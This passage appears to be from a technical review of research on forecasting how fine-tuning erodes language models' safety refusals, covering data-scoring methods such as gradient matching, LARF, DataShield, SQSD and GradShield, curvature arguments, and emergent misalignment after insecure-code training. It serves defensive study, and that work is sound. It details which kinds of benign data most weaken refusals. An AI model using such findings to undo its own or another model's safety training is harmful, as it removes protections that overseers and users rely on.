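Stock phrases had the lowest retention in all three models. NEST always produced the safest final model, but on Qwen this was because it started out much safer, and the existing model's answers had better retention there. In a further test on Llama, fine-tuning on GSM8K cut the refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock phrases (27% retention) and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST (51% retention). NEST answers are much longer than ordinary refusals, and the experiments do not separate the effect of length from that of content.

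Zhang and colleagues propose a score that a developer can compute before the later fine-tuning. It is the perplexity of the safety-trained model's answers under the original model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) log p(r | x) )

where r is an answer of T tokens to a prompt x, and p is the probability that the original model gives it. A low perplexity means that the original model could easily have written the answer itself. On Llama-3-8B, the average was 38.4 after training on stock phrases and 3.6 after training on NEST answers.

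Within each pairing of a model with a safety dataset, higher perplexity went with a larger rise in harm, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all pairings, the correlation was only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. Reducing perplexity below about 3 improved retention only slightly. The score therefore works better for comparing ways to safety-train one model than for choosing between models. It can't help choose fine-tuning data, because it is the same whichever dataset comes next.

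A more controlled test gives some support for this use. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt from Alpaca-7B, kept the safe ones, and trained the model to prefer answers selected from these by different rules. Random selection gave a harmful rate of 11.9% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after. Selecting the answers with the lowest perplexity gave 14.8% and 58.6%, while selecting those with the highest gave 12.9% and 65.8%. A developer who tested the three models only before fine-tuning would have picked the random-selection model, although the low-perplexity model was safer afterward.

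## Scoring training examples by their closeness to harmful data

A developer choosing between fine-tuning datasets, or cleaning one up, needs a way to score the training examples. Content filters often miss the examples that weaken safety training, so several research groups have scored examples by how closely their activations or gradients resemble those of known harmful data.

These scores are meant to help developers choose which examples to inspect or remove. Researchers test them by fine-tuning models on high-scoring and low-scoring examples and comparing the results. Such a test can show that a score ranks examples well, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how much refusal the model will lose after training on the whole dataset.

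### Comparing activations and gradients

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson removed examples with openly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly, then looked for risky examples among the rest. Their main reference set was ten requests for help with illegal activities, each with a harmful answer.

Their first method, representation matching, compares activations. If h(z) is the list of last-layer activations at the final token of example z, its similarity to a harmful example z′ is

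similarity = cos(h(z), h(z′))

Gradient matching instead estimates what training on z would do. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on z. After one training step on z with learning rate η,

loss on z′ before − loss on z′ after ≈ η g(z) · g(z′)

A large positive value means that training on z also makes the harmful answer in z′ more likely. The researchers used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether it is a refusal. They scaled the gradients to the same magnitude because short answers otherwise tended to score higher.

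On its own, this score failed. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 46.6%, but the 100 with the lowest scores gave 53.1%. On Dolly, the highest-scoring examples gave 4.9% and the lowest-scoring gave 47.9%. The researchers then added a second reference set, which paired the same ten requests with safe answers:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

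Here g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the two sets. Subtracting one from the other probably cancels what they share, such as the subject of the requests, and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

The table shows the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests, averaged over five runs. The rate was 0% before fine-tuning. The runs on whole datasets used larger batches and fewer epochs.

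| Training examples | Alpaca (%) | Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 highest by representation matching | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 highest by two-sided gradient matching | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 lowest by two-sided gradient matching | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

A hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the highest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage. The low end of the Dolly ranking is less convincing, since the examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones. Those runs varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

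Lists and mathematics scored high. All the top Alpaca examples by representation matching were lists, and 45 of the top 100 by gradient matching asked for one. Format alone accounted for some of the risk. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 randomly chosen mathematics examples gave 56.3%. He, Xia and Henderson suggest that such examples may teach the model to start its answers with something other than a refusal. This would fit the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer.

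On GSM8K, where every example is a mathematics problem, representation matching ranked the data in the wrong order. The top 100 examples gave 18.3% and the bottom 100 gave 47.3%. Two-sided gradient matching ranked the data correctly, with 53.4% for the top, 41.0% for a random sample and 19.4% for the bottom. However, the safest examples raised mathematics accuracy only from 18.4% to 19.2%, while random examples raised it to 21.0%.

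The rankings carried over to other models, though less strongly. Alpaca examples picked by representation matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat led to an attack success rate 58 points higher than random examples did on that model. The gap was 43 points on Llama-2-13B-Chat, 31 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B.

### Reading the layers that matter for refusal

The last layer may not be the best place to look. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), first search for the layer that most affects refusal. They strengthen or weaken the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, then count how many of 110 harmless but alarming-sounding instructions the model refuses, such as ones about how to "kill time". The layer with the largest change in refusals, relative to the change in weights, is the safety-sensitive one. It was the 13th in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and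 the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. Each example's score is then

score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

where r(z) is that layer's output at the end of the example. The other two terms are averages over 100 harmful requests, first with harmful answers and then with refusals.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on groups of 1,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 3.5% before fine-tuning, 18.5% after random examples, 39.0% after the highest-scoring examples and 0% after the lowest-scoring ones. With Dolly examples, the rate was 51.0% after random examples, 85.0% after the highest-scoring and 1.0% after the lowest-scoring. In both datasets, the lowest-scoring examples left the model safer than before fine-tuning. High-scoring answers tended to be long and set out point by point.

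LARF needs no gradients, which makes it fast. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for gradient matching.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, also read one layer but choose it without altering any weights. They take 100 harmful requests and subtract the average activations on refusals from the average on harmful answers, which gives a compliance direction v for each layer. They then pick the layer where the gap between refusals and harmful answers accounts for the largest share of the variance along v. This is the single-feature H-score from transfer learning, applied to a new problem. The score is

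score(z) = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average activation over the training answer and h(y) is the average over the model's own answer to the same prompt. It is a single-example version of the projection difference, which measures how much further a dataset's responses lie along a trait direction than the model's own. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers replace h(y) with the activation at the prompt's last token.

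Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama-3-8B on one GPU took 30 minutes with DataShield, about 10 minutes with LARF and three and a half hours with gradient matching. In 16 of 18 comparisons, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that DataShield scored highest damaged safety more than fine-tuning on LARF's top 1,000. Brainstorming and open questions were common among DataShield's highest-scoring examples, while classification and information extraction were common among its lowest. Junbo Zhang and colleagues computed the scores separately for each model, so they did not test whether one model's scores work for another.

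They also ranked the examples with Llama Guard, which scores only the text. On Dolly, this ranking did nearly as well as DataShield's for two of the three models. Attack success after training on the top 1,000 examples was 82.5% with Llama Guard and 91.0% with DataShield for Llama-3-8B, and 80.0% and 83.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Dolly does contain some questionable text, such as a high-scoring answer that explains how to fake a fever to skip school. An ordinary content filter is therefore worth trying first, although for Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was only 40.8% with Llama Guard's ranking, compared with 84.8% with DataShield's.

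### Comparing weight changes with danger and safety directions

Most of these tests compare only the top of a ranking, the bottom, and a random sample. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of their own score, SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation).

SQSD begins with two directions in weight space. The researchers train one copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and another copy, with DPO, on 10,000 safety comparisons. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For every training example z, they compute the change ΔW_m(z) that one training step would make to each weight matrix m, and then

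SQSD(z) = Σ_m [ cos(ΔW_m(z), V_danger,m) − cos(ΔW_m(z), V_safety,m) ]

A high score means that the example pushes the weights more towards the unsafe copy than towards the safe one. The cosine ignores the size of the change, which prevents short answers from dominating. They would otherwise dominate because their first and last tokens are hard to predict, and there are few other tokens to dilute the effect on the gradient.

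To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned a model separately on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered from highest to lowest score. They repeated this in 12 settings, covering every combination of three models, two datasets and two sources of unsafe examples (Aegis and BeaverTails). In 10 of the 12, attack success fell with each step from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. If the order were random, the chance of this happening in any one setting would be 1 in 120.

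They ran the same test on the older scores. The table shows attack success for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. The reward model is a ready-made network that rates how safe each example's text is. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives Kendall's τ between the order of the groups and their attack success, averaged over all six combinations of model and dataset. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking.

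| Score | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) | Mean of groups | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, Aegis | 45.3 | 28.4 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 0.97 |
| SQSD, BeaverTails | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 0.93 |
| Reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 19.7 | 0.55 |
| LARF | 84.2 | 70.9 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 37.6 | 0.32 |
| Gradient matching | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 0.17 |
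| Representation matching | 9.6 | 16.4 | 52.2 | 27.6 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 0.17 |

Gradient and representation matching did little better than chance. LARF's τ was at least 0.6 on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 but negative on Llama-2. A score can therefore perform very well in the paper that introduced it and fail on another model or in another group's implementation.

SQSD's score works well only if the researchers compute the danger term from weights at which safety is sensitive to further change, and finding those weights takes a pilot run. To score Dolly for Qwen3-8B, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 Dolly examples for about 6,250 steps and used the weights from step 5,850. A developer who had already trained the model for that long could test it directly. With less sensitive starting weights, attack success in the highest-scoring group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and attack success across the five groups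 no longer followed the order of their scores.

The second weakness is that the researchers sometimes chose the starting weights based on the results. In three of the 12 settings, they passed over the most sensitive weights. They say they did this when the resulting scores failed to predict the damage consistently. The success rate of 10 out of 12 is therefore probably inflated.

### Changing the harmful reference examples

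A developer's choice of reference examples can change what kind of data scores high. When He, Xia and Henderson replaced their illegal-activity examples with ten hate-speech examples, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were about mathematics or unit conversion. Attack success after training on these 100 was 40.2%, compared with 66.5% for the top 100 selected using the illegal-activity examples. In another test, using five illegal-activity examples instead of ten cut attack success from 54.8% to 17.1%, not far above the 13.0% for random data.

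The low end of the ranking varied less, and the lowest-scoring 100 examples gave between 4% and 11% across these changes. The choice of references may therefore matter less to a developer who wants a small, safe subset than to one who wants to find every risky example.

SQSD was less affected by a change of references. It ordered all five groups correctly in five of six settings with Aegis and five of six with BeaverTails. But the examples ranked worst differed between the two versions, and the top group for Qwen3-8B on Dolly gave 45.3% with one and 71.3% with the other.

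Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, report that a single harmful question is enough for their score. They measure a model's inclination to refuse that question by

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

since refusals often begin with "I" and harmful answers with "Sure". The risk of an example is the product of its training gradient and the gradient of S, so a high value means that training on it would lower S. They found this robust to the choice of question. Their main tests mixed openly harmful examples into ordinary datasets, though, and those are probably easier to detect than a risky list of household tips.

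### From ranked examples to a forecast for the whole dataset

The obvious way to forecast a dataset's effect is to add up or average its example scores. None of these researchers tested whether the total or average predicts the loss of refusal across a range of ordinary datasets.

Junbo Zhang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average DataShield score and GPT-4's rating of how compliant its answers were. But they did not fine-tune a model in that test, and a direction built to separate compliance from refusal should correlate with compliance. He, Xia and Henderson report an average gradient similarity to harmful data of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. Training on 100 random examples of each kind gave attack success rates of 39.4%, 41.0% and 13.0%, respectively. The Alpaca examples had the lowest similarity and did the least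 damage, but three points are too few to establish a relationship.

There is also a reason to doubt that scores should add up. Hu and colleagues define an example's true risk by leaving it out:

risk(x) = expected safety after training without x − expected safety after training on everything

They prove that their gradient score approximates this when the learning rate is small, with an error that grows with the number of training steps. But even exact values might not sum to the total damage. Suppose 1,000 examples teach the same habit and any 50 would be enough to teach it. Leaving out one changes nothing, so each example has a risk of zero, even though together they do all the damage.

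The SQSD results show a similar problem. If each example did a fixed amount of harm, the average attack success of the five groups would be about the same whichever score was used to divide the data. This assumes that each set of groups covers the dataset evenly, as the paper's description implies. In the table above, the average ranges from 19.3% to 37.6%, so an example's effect seems to depend on which other examples are in its group.

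The same researchers tracked how far the weights moved along the danger direction during training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, its weights moved quickly at first, but a safety rating of its answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the rating dropped below 1. Increasing the Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples would have raised a score summed over the examples roughly 17-fold, but the final movement increased only from about 8 to 12, while the rating fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

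DataShield's results show that the extremes reveal little about an entire dataset. The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen to challenge fine-tuned models. The last two columns show results after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and on the 8,000 left after DataShield removed the highest-scoring fifth.

| Model and dataset | Before | Lowest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest 1,000 | All 10,000 | Remaining 8,000 |
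|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 1.5 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 2.0 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 0.8 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 3.3 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

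The figure for Qwen2.5-7B on all 10,000 Dolly examples may be unreliable, because the paper reports the same three test results for a different model and filter.

For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 2.0%, but the 8,000 left after filtering still gave 60.0%. Much of the damage must have come from the middle of the ranking, and comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring examples misses this. On Alpaca, going from 1,000 random examples to 10,000 lowered attack success for Llama-3-8B but more than doubled it for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

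The size of the effect also varies with the model and training method, even when the ranking of the data holds. Xiao Wang and colleagues scored Dolly with Qwen3-8B and used the scores to group data for other models. Attack success followed the order of the groups every time. But after training on the top group, it was 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 55.1% for Qwen3-14B and 28.9% for Qwen3-32B. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B at a lower learning rate gave 10.7%. A developer could use such scores to decide which examples to remove, but not to estimate how often the model would still refuse harmful requests after training.

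### How much filtering helps

In the DataShield experiments, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the data eliminated 29% to 86% of the rise in attack success. Training on fewer examples explains little of this, since removing a fifth chosen by GradSafe, a weaker score, lowered attack success by only 2 to 6 points. Li and colleagues saw smaller benefits on datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics. Removing the 2,000 examples that LARF ranked highest, out of 10,000, lowered attack success by 0 to 6 points more than removing 2,000 at random.

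*Concept Influence* (2026) ranked real assistant conversations by how much each would contribute to a malicious persona, then trained a model on them, starting with the safest. As the amount of training data grew, the model became better at following instructions but less safe. Filtering reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

Gradient scores in particular take a lot of compute. Hu and colleagues estimate that theirs takes about as much as one epoch of fine-tuning, which doubles the compute for a single-epoch run. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduce this by computing gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the top-scoring 20% before training cut the success of GCG, an automated jailbreak, by up to 22% and largely preserved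 the models' other abilities. Reddy and colleagues use the scores only to rank examples, and say the scores don't need to predict the effect of removing an example.

They also tested whether gradients link insecure code to the unrelated harmful answers seen in emergent misalignment. The score separated insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model. Both figures come from models after the harmful fine-tuning, so a developer could not have obtained them before that fine-tuning.

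To turn any of these scores into a forecast, a developer would need results from many ordinary datasets, all used to fine-tune the same model with similar settings. They could then fit a line from average score to loss of refusal, as Wong and colleagues did for accuracy with LEEP and LogME. GradShield needs no forecast, because the developer first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the model, then scores and filters the examples only if the model fails. Hu and colleagues report attack success below 6% with this procedure, but it takes at least two fine-tuning runs whenever filtering is necessary.

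## What the starting weights do not show, and short trial runs

Most of the scores described so far are computed from a model's activations or gradients before fine-tuning. Those measurements can miss what happens later, and so can safety tests run before fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read activations, to train versions of Llama 3 8B for safety. On 40 harmful prompts, two of these versions scored 0.09 and 0.08 for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. After LoRA fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, they scored 0.83 and 0.91. Meta's own safety-trained version stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning, a difference that the models' starting behaviour did not reveal.

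### How curvature can bend training towards harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a model's first gradient can be misleading too. They measure safety as the average log probability that a model gives to a set of ideal answers, such as refusals. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

loss of safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the same kind of matrix that Guo and colleagues used to measure how sensitive refusals are to the weights. Each eigenvalue of F measures how sensitive safety is to changing the weights in one direction. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the d directions with the largest eigenvalues.

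This picture seems reassuring at first. On average, a random change to n weights has only d/n of its squared length in the sensitive subspace. With 100 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million, so fine-tuning on an unrelated task ought to be harmless. To explain why it often isn't, Springer and colleagues propose the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

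1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient g is almost at right angles to the sensitive subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace and ε is small.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the subspace: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

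After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + O(t³)

where θ* stands for the starting weights. The first term barely enters the sensitive subspace, but the second does, and it grows with the square of the training time. Since the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, it should grow roughly as γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

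Two parameters are enough to show the effect. Suppose that safety depends only on a, with a loss of 50a², and that b has no effect on it. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = ab − b

The gradient is (b, a − 1), which is (0, −1) at the start, so the first update changes only b. Once b is above zero, the gradient also has a component along a, and training pushes a down. In the limit of very small steps, the path is a = 1 − cosh t and b = sinh t.

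| Training time t | b | a | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | −0.081 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.888 | −0.337 | 5.7 |

A forecast that extrapolated linearly from the first gradient would set *a* to zero in every row, and so predict no loss of safety. Curvature can also steer training away from a sensitive direction, in which case the first gradient would predict a loss of safety that does not occur.

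Any score that uses only the gradients at the starting weights has this weakness. In the theorem behind GradShield, an example's risk depends on gradients at all the weights that training passes through, but Hu and colleagues compute the score only at the starting weights. They report that this works well, but their main tests use openly harmful examples, whose initial gradients probably point towards harm. Springer and colleagues treat that as a separate case, in which damage starts immediately and grows as t².

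Fine-tuning on harmless data can do a lot of damage to safety training even when the data's gradients look safe. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of openly harmful data. Full fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second gradient-based ranking and a version of the model that had received extra safety training, the examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). This fits the curvature argument but doesn't prove it, because the rankings may be poor. He, Xia and Henderson had already found that a similar one-sided gradient score failed on Alpaca.

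### The assumptions and the experiments

The growth law assumes that the model starts perfectly safe by its own measure, although an appendix relaxes this. It also assumes that training follows a smooth path of tiny steps, and it covers only an initial period of unknown length. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if all three parts of their condition hold, and they did not measure the third.

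The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that the loss of safety is at least a term of order t⁴ minus an error of order t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the lower bound could be negative. The two-parameter example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. For a real model, the fourth-power law is a plausible conjecture.

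Guo and colleagues tested the first part of the condition by estimating F from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. They found a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. This pattern was partly unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. Their comparison of refusals with answers to science questions is better evidence. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the total of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for the science answers.

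Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety training on about 10,000 examples made the largest eigenvalues roughly 100 times smaller in most layers. Refusal still collapsed after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, although it should have been much harder to disrupt according to the quadratic formula. Low sensitivity at the start therefore does not guarantee that refusal will last.

In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. The table shows the average harm score, from 1 to 5, of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests. "Alpaca, top 100" contains the examples that gradient matching ranked as riskiest for Llama-2.

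| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
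| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They compared these results with an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in sensitive directions:

overlap = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, vec writes it out as a list, and R is the random matrix that compresses that list. With full fine-tuning, the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets had clearly higher overlap than the benign ones. The top 100 Alpaca examples did not, although training on them caused nearly as much harm. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship with harm. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama caused no harm, which seems to conflict with the claim that damage is inevitable.

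Springer and colleagues present the overlap score as a way to assess risk in advance. But ΔW doesn't exist until fine-tuning has finished, so the score could replace a safety test but not the training run. A true forecast would need the curvature term, which they consider too expensive to compute. The whole matrix ∇g certainly is, but the third part of the condition needs only its product with g, and

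∇g g ≈ [g(θ*) − g(θ* − ηg)] / η

for a small step η. A developer could estimate this by taking one small training step and comparing the gradients before and after it. That would amount to a trial run with a single update. Nobody has shown that it predicts refusal, and Su and Zhang's failed forecasts of forgetting are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from such small changes.

### Do safety directions exist?

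Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any set of directions belongs specifically to safety. They define their candidate subspace much as LoX does, by taking the strongest directions of the weight change that safety training produced. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and measured what share of each weight change lay in the subspace:

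share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The share was about the same for mathematics as for harmful data, and no higher than for random subspaces of the same size, so it does not help a forecaster tell dangerous datasets from safe ones.

The directions did affect behaviour, though. Keeping only the part of the update inside the subspace preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harm, than keeping a random part of the same size. In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics problems and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. The researchers conclude that any training has large effects in these directions.

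They also looked for safety directions outside this subspace by comparing the main directions of different weight changes. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two changes, with k₁ and k₂ directions each. Their overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one set contains the other. If safety had its own directions, harmful fine-tuning and safety training should overlap strongly, since one undoes the other. In the models' standard versions, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics training. In versions trained only for safety, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics. Activations gave a similar result, with two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapping less with each other than with mathematics questions.

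These findings contradict Springer and colleagues less than they seem to, because the curvature argument depends only on directions being sensitive for safety, not specific to it. The two groups also define their subspaces differently, one by gradients at the finished model and the other by the path safety training took to reach it. The findings do cast doubt on initial orthogonality. If mathematics and safety share their most effective directions, an ordinary dataset may push on sensitive weights from the first update. The first gradient would then show a risk, but it would do so for almost any useful dataset.

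The activation result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Two groups of activations can occupy nearly the same subspace and still lie on opposite sides of a line through it. This would explain why simple classifiers could separate harmful from harmless prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The dispute matters for defences as well as forecasts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts every weight update to directions that leave the model's outputs on a set of harmful prompts unchanged. Ponkshe and colleagues would expect such restrictions to limit useful learning. Springer and colleagues object that the sensitive directions rotate during training, so a fixed restriction goes out of date. Their curvature argument alone would not defeat this defence. In the two-parameter example, a one-off check of the first gradient fails, but removing the a component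 from every update would keep a at zero.

### What the first few updates reveal

A trial run avoids most of these theoretical difficulties because it has the same curvature, optimiser and learning rate as the full run. Hu and colleagues show that a trial run can reveal a problem quickly. They fine-tuned three models on 100 examples from harmful question-and-answer pairs and the Samsum dialogue summaries, then checked each model's most likely first word in reply to harmful requests.

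At the start, that word was "I", as in "I cannot", for every request to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and for about 85% of those to Qwen2.5-7B. By the end it was almost always "Sure". The change took 10 to 15 updates in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 20 to 25 in Llama-2. The difference between the logits of "I" and "Sure", which GradShield uses as its safety measure, began to fall just as attack success began to rise.

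This measure takes very little compute because it needs only one pass through the model per harmful request, with no text to generate and no judge to grade it. It can also work for answers that don't begin with "Sure". When the researchers made every harmful training answer begin with "I can help with this", their filter still held attack success to 7%. But like a keyword count, the measure would be less suited to a model trained like GPT-5.

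These runs included openly harmful data, so their timing may not apply to ordinary datasets. However, most of the damage in the benign runs on Samsum and SQL Create Context also came within ten updates, which suggests that the same timing sometimes applies.

The table compares the compute for trial runs and estimators under the settings of Hu and colleagues' main experiments, which used 1,100 examples, three epochs and batches of eight, or about 414 updates. It assumes that computing gradients takes about twice as much compute as running the model forwards, a common rule of thumb.

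| Method | Share of the full run's compute |
|---|---|
| Trial run of 25 updates | 6% |
| One forward pass per example, as in LogME | 11% |
| One gradient per example, as in GradShield | 33% |
| Trial run of half the updates | 50% |

With ten times as much data, 25 updates would take 0.6% of the compute, while the other shares would stay the same. If the trial consists of the first updates of the planned run, the developer can continue the run afterwards, and the only extra work is the testing. By contrast, the pilot run for SQSD, the score from Wang and colleagues, took thousands of updates.

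Estimators are still useful because a gradient score can identify which examples to remove, while a trial run only shows that something in the data is causing a problem. A developer with 50 candidate datasets would also need to run 50 trials, each with its own safety tests.

### Small trials and temporary harm

Another way to save compute is to fine-tune on a small sample of the data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples, so their results can be used to check this approach. The table shows attack success after LoRA fine-tuning.

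| Model | Extra safety examples beforehand | After 100 Alpaca examples (%) | After 5,000 Alpaca examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10,000 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The small runs greatly underestimated the damage and were also poor at ranking the models. Kendall's τ between the two columns is 0.2, so the small run put a random pair of models in the right order 60% of the time. Someone using the small run to choose between the three Llama models would have picked the one without extra safety training, although the one with 10,000 extra examples was safer after the full run. With full fine-tuning, where most of the damage happened within the first 100 examples, τ was 0.6. Six models are too few for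 precise figures, but a sample of 100 clearly can't replace one of 5,000 when LoRA delays the damage.

A short run can also exaggerate the problem. When Wang and colleagues put alarming keywords at the end of each harmless instruction, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with harmful requests rose early and had largely fallen back by update 300. A developer who tested the model near the peak might have rejected a dataset that would have done little lasting damage.

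### Harm that appears late

Emergent misalignment can take much longer to appear than a loss of refusal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) took GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. To test for misalignment, they had each copy complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, and they counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

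The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed it on both random seeds, and three others showed it on one. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation. Size is the easiest predictor in this report to obtain because a developer knows it before training.

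Model size is also a crude predictor. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the correlation depends mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The correlation may also reflect differences between model families rather than size. Starting behaviour was even less useful. Models that scored better before fine-tuning lost more after training on insecure code, but their starting score hardly predicted the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15).

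The open-model runs lasted about 40 updates, and the researchers saved the model every few updates. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved version that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. They also measured how much of the training task, writing insecure code, that version had learned.

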